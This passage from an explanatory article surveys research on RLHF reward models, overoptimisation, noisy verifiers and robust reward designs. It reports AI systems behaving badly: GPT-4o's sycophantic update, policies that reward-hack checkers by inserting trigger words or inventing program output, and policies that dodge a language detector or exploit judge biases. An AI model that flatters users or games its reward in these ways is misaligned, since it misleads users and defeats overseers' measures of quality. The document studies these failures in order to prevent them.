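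A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on user ratings. With 20% of the weight on user ratings and the rest on the primary signal, the frank answer leads by 0.2 points. With 30% on user ratings, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. If the initial policy gives both equally often and the KL penalty's β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 12% of the time under the first weighting and 88% under the second.

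The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Several checks had failed to catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results from the evaluations and trial, and it released the update.

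The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people tend to reward agreement in the moment, as some evidence on annotators suggests, their ratings will favour a sycophantic model in both training and the trial. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

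OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed, or whether less training on the same mix of signals would have produced a better model. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

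## How much depends on the choice of RL algorithm?

Studies that change one part of training at a time can separate the effect of the RL algorithm from the effects of the reward model and the data.

### Changing one part at a time

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this kind. It started from Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and tested each trained policy on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training.

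The choice of preference data had the largest effect. When the team trained the model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena users to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The paper's headline gain of up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness is the best policies' improvement over the starting model, not over policies trained on other data. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

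The team then trained with both PPO and DPO on the same labelled pairs from five datasets. The table shows the average over all benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but the choice of dataset changed the average score by 6.3 points under either algorithm. Even a small change to the labels could help as much as switching from DPO to PPO. UltraFeedback contains AI ratings of several aspects of each response. Ranking responses by the average of these ratings, instead of by one overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0.

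PPO was better than DPO at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (2.5). Its safety advantage came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered safety less with PPO than with DPO. PPO took about three days per run, compared with nine hours for DPO. Larger batches made PPO five times faster but lowered its average by 0.6 points, so batch size mattered nearly as much as the choice between the two algorithms.

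Ivison and colleagues compared reward models of two sizes, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of datasets. They used each one for PPO and for best-of-16 selection on the benchmarks that call for long answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO: GSM8K (school maths) | PPO: AlpacaEval 2 | PPO: all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
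| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The last three reward models all beat the first on RewardBench and in best-of-16 selection, but only one of them raised PPO's overall average, by 0.6 points, mostly through better maths scores.

These results support part of the contention, because the labels mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. But they undercut the claim about the reward model, because with the same labels, using a reward model five times as large for PPO raised the average score by no more than switching from DPO to PPO did. Ivison and colleagues rank preference data first in importance, the algorithm second and the reward model third.

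In maths, PPO may have limited accuracy more than the reward model did. The reward model could pick out correct answers that PPO didn't train the policy to give reliably. When the larger UltraFeedback reward model chose among 16 answers from the starting policy, 67% of the chosen GSM8K answers were right. PPO with the same reward model reached 58%, and the team's best PPO run, which used GSM8K's own training questions, reached 62%.

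The contention has more support on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares open-ended answers. Win rates differed by up to 5.9 points between reward models, while PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on average. This is the closest the study comes to testing subjective preferences, but the judge was GPT-4, which also supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback.

Newer results allow a similar comparison on a small scale. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with two learned reward models and with the answer key. They used both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

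| Source of reward | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B reward model | 70.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| Answer key | 74.3% | 78.4% |

Changing the RL algorithm moved accuracy by about 1.5 to 4 points, as did swapping one learned reward model for the other. The choice of reward model can matter much more for another policy. With Dr. GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% with one reward model and 52.5% with the other.

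### Is it better to raise the reward faster?

Simpler RL methods began to compete with PPO in 2024. Ivison and colleagues cite *Back to Basics* (2024), which found that REINFORCE, one of the oldest RL algorithms, worked well after some adjustments for language models. REINFORCE raises the probability of a sampled response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. Like GRPO, it doesn't use PPO's separate estimate of the expected reward.

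PPO and GRPO limit each update using the ratio between the new and old probability of each token (a word or part of a word). *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ratio is a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO stops the increase, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81, which a typical lower limit of 0.8 permits, although 19% of the total probability has moved. The paper's algorithm, DPPO, instead limits how much probability moves.

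Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO using the same fixed 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They trained Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback and Qwen3-4B on HH-RLHF. In both cases, DPPO raised the learned reward much faster and reached a higher final level. The Qwen model trained with DPPO won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a record for that leaderboard.

A faster rise in the proxy reward is an improvement only while true quality rises with it. In the invented RL example from the previous section, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is 55. An optimiser that gets there in half the time saves computing power. But if it runs as long as the slower one and reaches a divergence of 220, the gold reward falls to 0.90. An optimiser would raise the peak only if it found better responses at the same proxy reward. The reward curves for DPPO and GRPO can't show whether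 that happens.

The AlpacaEval result is better evidence, since it comes from a separate judge. But Ivison and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark can keep rising while others fall. When they extended PPO to three passes through the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose throughout, but scores for following exact instructions peaked halfway through the first pass and maths scores peaked at the end of it. Lowering the KL weight, β, also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered maths scores. With the larger reward model, β could be set lower than with the smaller one before overall performance fell.

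An optimiser can ruin a policy even when the reward is perfect. Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems, using a program to check its answers. The model could already sometimes solve each problem, so a stable algorithm should eventually have taught it to solve them all. DPPO came close, while several other algorithms improved for a time and then collapsed. The main cause was at most 0.5% of updates, which sharply lowered the probability of tokens the model had been very likely to produce. Blocking only these updates stabilised training.

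### DPO can overoptimise too

DPO can overoptimise without a separate reward model partly because its loss depends only on how the odds between the two answers in a pair change. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 10% (real responses are far less likely). Training could lower the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The odds are now 10 to 1 and the loss has fallen, yet the policy gives the preferred answer half as often. The 14.5 percentage points of probability that the two answers lost have gone to responses that nobody compared. PPO would sample such responses and score them, however imperfectly, whereas DPO trains only on the compared answers.

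DPO's β can also be very small. Ivison and colleagues got their best results with 0.01. At that value, an implicit score gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, requires the policy to change the odds between two answers by a factor of e^100. In a 500-token response, that means changing each token's probability by only about 20%. But such a small β still allows DPO to move the policy very far to fit a moderate preference.

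After DPO on the Nectar data, the model's coding score fell from 45.1 to 39.0, while after PPO on the same data it was 45.6. The pattern was similar with StackExchange data. This is consistent with DPO damaging abilities that its preference pairs don't cover. The final scores don't show whether coding improved before it declined, as it would in a typical case of overoptimisation.

### Random errors weaken the reward signal

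Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest place to study which reward errors RL can absorb, because researchers know the right answers and can add errors deliberately. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. They consider a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0 and makes two kinds of mistake. It accepts some wrong answers (false positives) and rejects some right ones (false negatives). If the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, then

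average reward = false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate) × true reward

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of the 1 it would be without noise. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so the constant 0.2 drops out and only the smaller gap matters. This gap, called J, plays the same role as 1 − 2e does for preference labels flipped at rate e.

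*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this factor affects GRPO. In its simplified model, the policy learns if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets steadily worse if it is negative. As long as J stays positive, random errors slow training without changing where it ends. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, the direction of learning also changed at zero. Because real training runs are finite, however, slower learning can still lower the accuracy a run reaches. At a J of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for a clean reward.

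El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, noisy rewards lower the accuracy at which GRPO settles, however long it trains. The exact solution of the standard objective shows why. Suppose a policy starts with 50% right answers and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.25. With a clean reward, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and divergence gives 98% right answers. If noise halves the average reward gap between right and wrong answers (J = 0.5), that falls to 88%. Halving β brings it back to 98%.

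El Mansouri and colleagues correct the reward as CleanRM does, by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J. In the example with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would without errors. For Dr. GRPO, this has the same effect as lowering β and taking larger steps. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the correction, so the researchers also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

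| False positives / false negatives | Dr. GRPO, uncorrected | Dr. GRPO, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | – |
| 10% / 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 30% / 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% / 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% |

These results are for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. The correction was also tested on learned reward models, with their scores converted to a yes or no. It raised accuracy in maths by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO, and by up to 1.5 points in programming.

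However, J did not predict which learned reward model would train the better policy. The researchers estimated J at 0.59 for AceMath and 0.46 for the Llama reward model, yet uncorrected training with AceMath gave worse results in all three comparisons. This may be because they estimated the error rates on correct answers whose numbers they had altered, and these altered answers may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes.

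### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that a policy can't influence when an error occurs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can, using GRPO-style training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and building specific faults into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but mostly left final accuracy unchanged. Results were very different when the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word.

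| Fault in the checker | Final accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | Normal learning |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | Collapse |

The results differ because each word tends to accompany a different kind of response. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of an otherwise sensible calculation. Once every response earned full reward, the rewards gave the policy nothing more to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the policy wrote a short program and then made up its output. For the sum above, it gave about −33, when the right answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this until the policy hardly ever calculated correctly.

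Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger's effect depends largely on how often it appears before training and whether responses that contain it are otherwise better or worse than average. Frequent triggers caused collapse when they accompanied worse responses and a plateau when they accompanied better ones. Rare triggers that accompanied worse responses did little harm, because other responses received higher rewards and the trigger became even rarer.

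The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome. One checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number, and accuracy plateaued. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side. The new checker made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, because it consistently pushed the policy towards errors on that side.

False negatives were much less dangerous. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, another small model, repeated English words in a way that the language detector did not classify as English. Both then learned arithmetic.

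When a correct checker was used in one of every ten training steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a correct checker in every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Why the 2026 results seem to conflict

Two papers have contradictory titles. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks and flipped the test results at random. The average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean result (0.890) at error rates up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong answer keys lowered maths accuracy by 8 to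 10 points. With half the keys wrong, none of five modified algorithms did noticeably better than plain GRPO.

The papers studied different kinds of errors. In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for a whole group of responses and drew new errors each time a problem came up. A reversed group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but most groups push it in the right one, so with 20% reversals the average push still has 60% of its normal strength. Errors in individual responses also scramble the ranking within a group, and did more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to between 0.854 and 0.864.

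In Zhu and Kang's experiment, each wrong answer key was fixed and came from the model's own mistakes. A checker using such a key rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer that the model is already inclined to give, so J is negative for that question even if it is positive for the whole dataset. Gupta and Joshi class these as errors that a policy can't exploit, presumably because no single trick works on every question. That would explain why they cause a steady loss and not a collapse. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

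Zhu and Kang also explain some of the earlier optimism about noisy rewards. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answer keys and found that 16.4% were right. They also corrected a real dataset of database queries in which 372 of 600 examples contained errors. Models trained on the original were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the corrected version.

Other disagreements come from differences in training setup. Random errors reduced performance much more in El Mansouri's experiments than in Plesner's, but El Mansouri's team used a KL penalty and left out the usual clipping of large updates. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the clipping raised one result under noise by about six points.

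The policy's earlier training matters as well. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model still reached 72.0% accuracy with the rewards for 40% of maths questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences to how much relevant material a model was trained on before RL. Qwen models tolerated wrong labels in maths and science, but on unfamiliar graph puzzles they got worse once half the labels were wrong, as Llama did in maths.

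Rahman and colleagues also describe a fast rise in reward that was a bad sign. When they trained on only eight maths problems, Llama's reward levelled off after 55 steps and its accuracy on a separate maths test rose by 10.8 points. The reward of a small Qwen maths model kept rising for 302 steps, and its accuracy rose by 29.7 points. Llama had mostly memorised the answers. Training Llama further on maths texts and worked solutions before RL made it behave more like Qwen. Since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, the published results may overstate how well RL tolerates errors.

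### How far this carries over to learned rewards

A learned reward model always gives the same response the same score, so its errors repeat, unlike the random errors in these experiments, even if the errors in its labels were random. Flipped labels can cause a lasting error in the model, such as the stronger length bias that Wu found. RL's success with randomly flipped rewards is therefore not evidence that it works with a reward model fitted to randomly flipped labels.

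Shared biases look much more like triggers. The results of Egashira and colleagues suggest that a bias towards length would at first cause a plateau, because long answers are common before training and, within the usual range, often better than short ones. But the policy can keep adding padding, because a learned score has no fixed maximum. With a checker, the reward can't exceed 1, so the policy has no incentive to go further once every response contains the trigger.

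Experiments with AI judges support the comparison. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in judges that score answers against written rubrics. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases less closely tied to the task. Plesner and colleagues replaced their test results with a judge's predictions. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and its score later fell while the judge's reward kept rising. They ran each judge only once, but the run with the smaller judge looks like ordinary overoptimisation.

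The comparison does not apply when people genuinely disagree about which of two good answers is better. A false positive is an answer that the checker should have rejected, and in these cases nobody can say which answer should be rejected.

### When the reward model is right

Even if a reward model has learned exactly how opinion is divided, the policy may not preserve that division, because the standard objective sharpens preferences when β is small. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and the policy initially gives both equally often. With a β of 1, the optimal policy keeps the 70/30 split, but with a β of 0.1 it gives A 99.98% of the time. Researchers call this preference collapse. Ivison and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for most of their PPO runs, for which the optimal policy would give B only about once in 23 million responses. A single pass of training moves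 the policy towards this optimum but stops well short of it.

Collapse can satisfy more users than preserving the split. If the policy can't tell who is asking, always giving A satisfies 70% of users, while giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But under collapse, the other 30% never get the answer they prefer. Setting β to 1 would also preserve a share of wrong answers, and it keeps the split only if the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer. If the policy already gave A 90% of the time, it would end up giving A 95% of the time.

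The choice of algorithm matters here too. When a policy gives A and B equally often, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns their scores into +1 and −1, however large or small the gap was. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for how an idealised GRPO changes the probability p of the higher-scoring answer from one round to the next. With p_ref as its probability under the reference policy, and leaving out a small constant, it is

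new p = σ( log( p_ref / (1 − p_ref) ) + 1 / ( β × √( p(1 − p) ) ) )

With β at 1 and equal starting odds, the share of responses that give A rises over four iterations from 50% to 88%, 96%, 99.3% and more than 99.99%. The formula doesn't include the size of the score gap, so a 51/49 split of opinion would collapse just as quickly. Dr. GRPO skips dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and would settle at 70/30.

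GRPO may train a policy to give only one of several answers that everyone likes equally. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model of GRPO without a KL penalty, the policy ends up giving only whichever of the equally good answers was most likely at the start. If a policy initially gives two equally good answers 40% and 35% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time, the model predicts that it will end up giving only the first.

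## Which reward-model designs hold up better under optimisation?

A reward model does the most damage when it gives a response a high score on little evidence, because the optimiser moves the policy towards such responses. Some designs lower the score where the evidence seems thin. Others change how the reward model learns, or replace the learned score with written criteria and an AI judge. Most tests use artificial label errors and another model to measure quality, so their results apply much more to noise than to differences of taste.

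### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same job. On responses like those in the training data, the members should give similar scores. On unfamiliar responses they have to extrapolate, and their scores should diverge. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
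- the minimum, which is the lowest score from any member
- the mean minus λ × the variance of the members' scores

The table applies all three to invented scores from five reward models, with λ at 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sound answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Unusual, better answer | 3.5, 1.5, 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
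| Poor answer that one model overrates | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the poor answer above the ordinary one because one member gives it an unusually high score. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the poor answer last. But the minimum also ranks the unusual answer below the ordinary one, because one member gives it a low score. All three rules rank the padded answer first.

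The ensemble members also need a common zero point. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so one member might score everything three points lower than the others, and the minimum would then be that member's score.

Coste and colleagues repeated OpenAI's gold-reward experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the usual rate of disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

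With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when 25% of the labels were flipped. Using the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but using the mean did not when the labels contained errors.

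The next table shows how often the final responses had a higher gold reward than those obtained with a single reward model when 25% of labels were flipped.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-12,500: mean / variance penalty | PPO: mean / variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7% / 61.3% | 50.8% / 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3% / 73.8% | 56.2% / 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, averaging the ensemble members' rewards accounts for most of the gain. The penalty matters more under PPO, probably because PPO can keep moving the policy towards outputs that one member overrates. During PPO on the noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold with averaging alone, but only about 20% with the penalty.

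Neither cautious rule fully prevented overoptimisation under PPO on its own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The ensembles kept their advantage when the researchers flipped 35% of the labels, and there was no later decline in a run more than three times as long.

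These results are good for random labelling error, but they do not directly apply to the disagreement that the label flips were meant to imitate. Five reward models trained on the same votes could all learn the majority's taste and agree, so their variance would not show that a response divides people.

### When the members share a mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues replied two months later in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different rewards once a policy had moved away from that data, which is why combining them helps. Similarly, in one of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, optimising against the member with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against others with a lower loss did.

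In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in the later fitting to preferences. Both kinds beat single reward models, but policies could still raise the score without improving because all the members of an ensemble made similar errors.

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If each of k members has error variance s², and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, the error variance of their mean is

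s² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ) / k )

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table uses the earlier example, in which quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1 and best-of-100 selection could have reached a quality of at most 2.5.

| Reward model | Error variance | Quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Mean of 5, unrelated errors | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Mean of 5, correlation 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
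| Mean of 100, correlation 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.0 |

If the errors of the reward models in an ensemble have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size can do no better than two models with uncorrelated errors. Models trained on the same human labels also share the annotators' biases, so an ensemble can reduce only the errors that come from randomness in training and gaps in the data.

### Why too much caution costs quality

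Robust optimisation applies the same kind of caution without training several reward models. It assumes that the true scores lie within a certain distance of the learned ones and optimises for the worst case in that range. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) measures this distance with the Wasserstein metric, which reflects how far one distribution has to shift to become another. For a single prompt, this means that an imagined adversary may change the responses' scores by a total of at most δ points.

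The standard approach looks for the policy with the best average score after the adversary has done its worst. The most harmful move is to take all δ points from the response that the policy gives most often, so the policy maximises

average score − δ × (probability of the most likely response)

This penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response it favours. With a large δ, the best policy gives good and bad responses equal probability.

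Wang and colleagues minimise regret instead, which is the gap between the policy's average score and the best score available under the same altered scores. The worst-case regret is

( highest, over responses i, of score(i) + δ × (1 − probability of i) ) − average score

Now the adversary does the most harm by adding its points to a promising response that the policy rarely gives. Adding them to a response with a very low score does little harm, so the policy has no reason to give that response unless δ is large. The table shows the best policy under each approach for three responses with learned scores of 3, 2 and 0.

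| Budget δ | Standard worst case | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 75% / 25% / 0% |
| 4 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 63% / 38% / 0% |
| 6 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 56% / 39% / 6% |

With a budget of 6, the standard approach gives the worst response as often as the best. If the learned scores are right, average quality falls from 3 to 1.7 under the standard approach and to 2.4 under the regret approach. Taking the minimum score across an ensemble has a similar drawback, because it rejects a good but unusual answer whenever one member gives it a low score.

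The paper proves that the regret approach gives at least as much true quality as the standard one if the reward model ranks the responses correctly. This guarantee is limited, because with a correct ranking the policy would do best by always giving the top-scoring response, without any protection against overoptimisation. Overoptimisation becomes harmful when the reward model misranks the highest-scoring responses, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

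Listing every possible response to a prompt is impossible, so the practical method uses the groups of responses that GRPO samples. It adds a bonus to the learned reward, mostly for responses that score high relative to how often the policy produces them, and it raises the budget as the policy moves away from its starting point. It has no separate KL penalty and needs little extra computation.

For the main test, the team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on HH-RLHF prompts. The learned reward model agreed with a larger one, used as the gold standard, on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold reward at any point in training, as a gain over the initial policy and averaged over five runs.

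| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Standard worst case | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The standard worst-case method did much worse than plain PPO. Changing the target to regret closed most of that gap, but the simpler regret method still did slightly worse than PPO, and only the full version beat GRPO. The full version also had an advantage that a developer might lack, because the paper's procedure uses the stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings.

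Both ensembles also fell below PPO, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. This may be partly because Coste and colleagues compared quality at the end of training, after optimising against a single reward model had already reduced it, while Wang and colleagues compared the best point of each run. A cautious reward can lead to lower peak quality and still be safer for a developer who can't tell when the peak occurs. Coste and colleagues also added label errors, which gave the ensembles more to correct.

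The regret method does not protect people with unusual preferences. It allows each user to value a response differently, but it defines the true reward as the average over users.

### Restraining the scores

Other designs try to make the reward model less erratic. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfident scores to the features the final layer uses to compute them. During Bradley–Terry training, the final layer's weights hardly changed in overall size, but the features grew larger and more variable. On unfamiliar responses, the size of the features shifted, and the scores shifted with it.

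Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that keeps the average score in each training batch near zero:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

The authors describe this as a penalty on extreme scores, but the formula is more selective. A batch with one score of +10 and one of −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. Because batches are random, though, the penalty also discourages pairs from having very different average scores, and its expected size is

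(overall average)² + (variance of the pairs' averages) / (pairs per batch)

The penalty limits the part of the scores that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves unconstrained, but not the gap between the two scores in each pair. In the experiments, the features became less variable.

Hong and colleagues first used an existing reward model to supply the labels and tested how well new reward models reproduced its rankings. Responses from language models absent from the training data reduced this agreement more than new prompts did. The penalised reward model did best on all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses. When the team trained a policy with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, the gold reward kept rising under the penalised reward model but levelled off halfway through training under the ordinary one.

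They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a high-quality preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench. In its hard pairs, the worse answer is longer and better formatted, while in its easy pairs the better answer is.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
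| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy did not change, because the reward model gained almost exactly as much on hard pairs as it lost on the others, as one would expect if it relied less on style. This is still useful, because an optimiser can add length and headings to any response. A small policy trained with λ at 0.001 wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%.

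If users really prefer headings and fuller answers, a reward model that ignores style misses part of what they want. Accuracy on RM-Bench can't show this, because the benchmark treats style as a distraction.

*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for tasks that combine images and text, tests a related penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards zero. Its developers tried weights up to 0.1 but left the penalty out of their standard recipe. *reWordBench* (2025) instead trains a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This training reduced the loss of accuracy when the researchers altered the test inputs, even in ways quite unlike paraphrasing, but not on safety questions, which the training data did not cover. An AI judge preferred the outputs chosen with this reward model to those chosen with an ordinary one.

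### A Bayesian reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* describes a reward model, BNRM, that changes the final layer itself. An ordinary final layer mixes thousands of features with positive and negative weights. BNRM converts them into 1,024 factors and computes

score = sum over factors of (strength in this response) × (weight shared by all responses)

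The strengths and weights cannot be negative. Both are probability distributions. Training draws random values from them, and a penalty pulls them towards a fixed starting assumption. The design encourages most factors to stay near zero. If a factor sometimes helps to explain a label but is unreliable across the dataset, its shared weight should shrink, which reduces its influence on every score.

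The developers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 preference pairs, with and without random flips. The table compares BNRM with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The training pairs come from Unified-Feedback, and the other three tests use different data.

| Test | Bradley–Terry: clean / 25% flipped | BNRM: clean / 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8% / 66.0% | 74.2% / 71.8% |
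| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% / 61.5% | 83.6% / 78.3% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% / 65.8% | 75.2% / 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% / 61.1% | 72.5% / 67.6% |

BNRM was more accurate than the ordinary model in every comparison. Much of its advantage has little to do with the added errors, since it already led by 5 to 13 points on the original labels. The added errors lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 4.6 points on average and BNRM's by 3.4.

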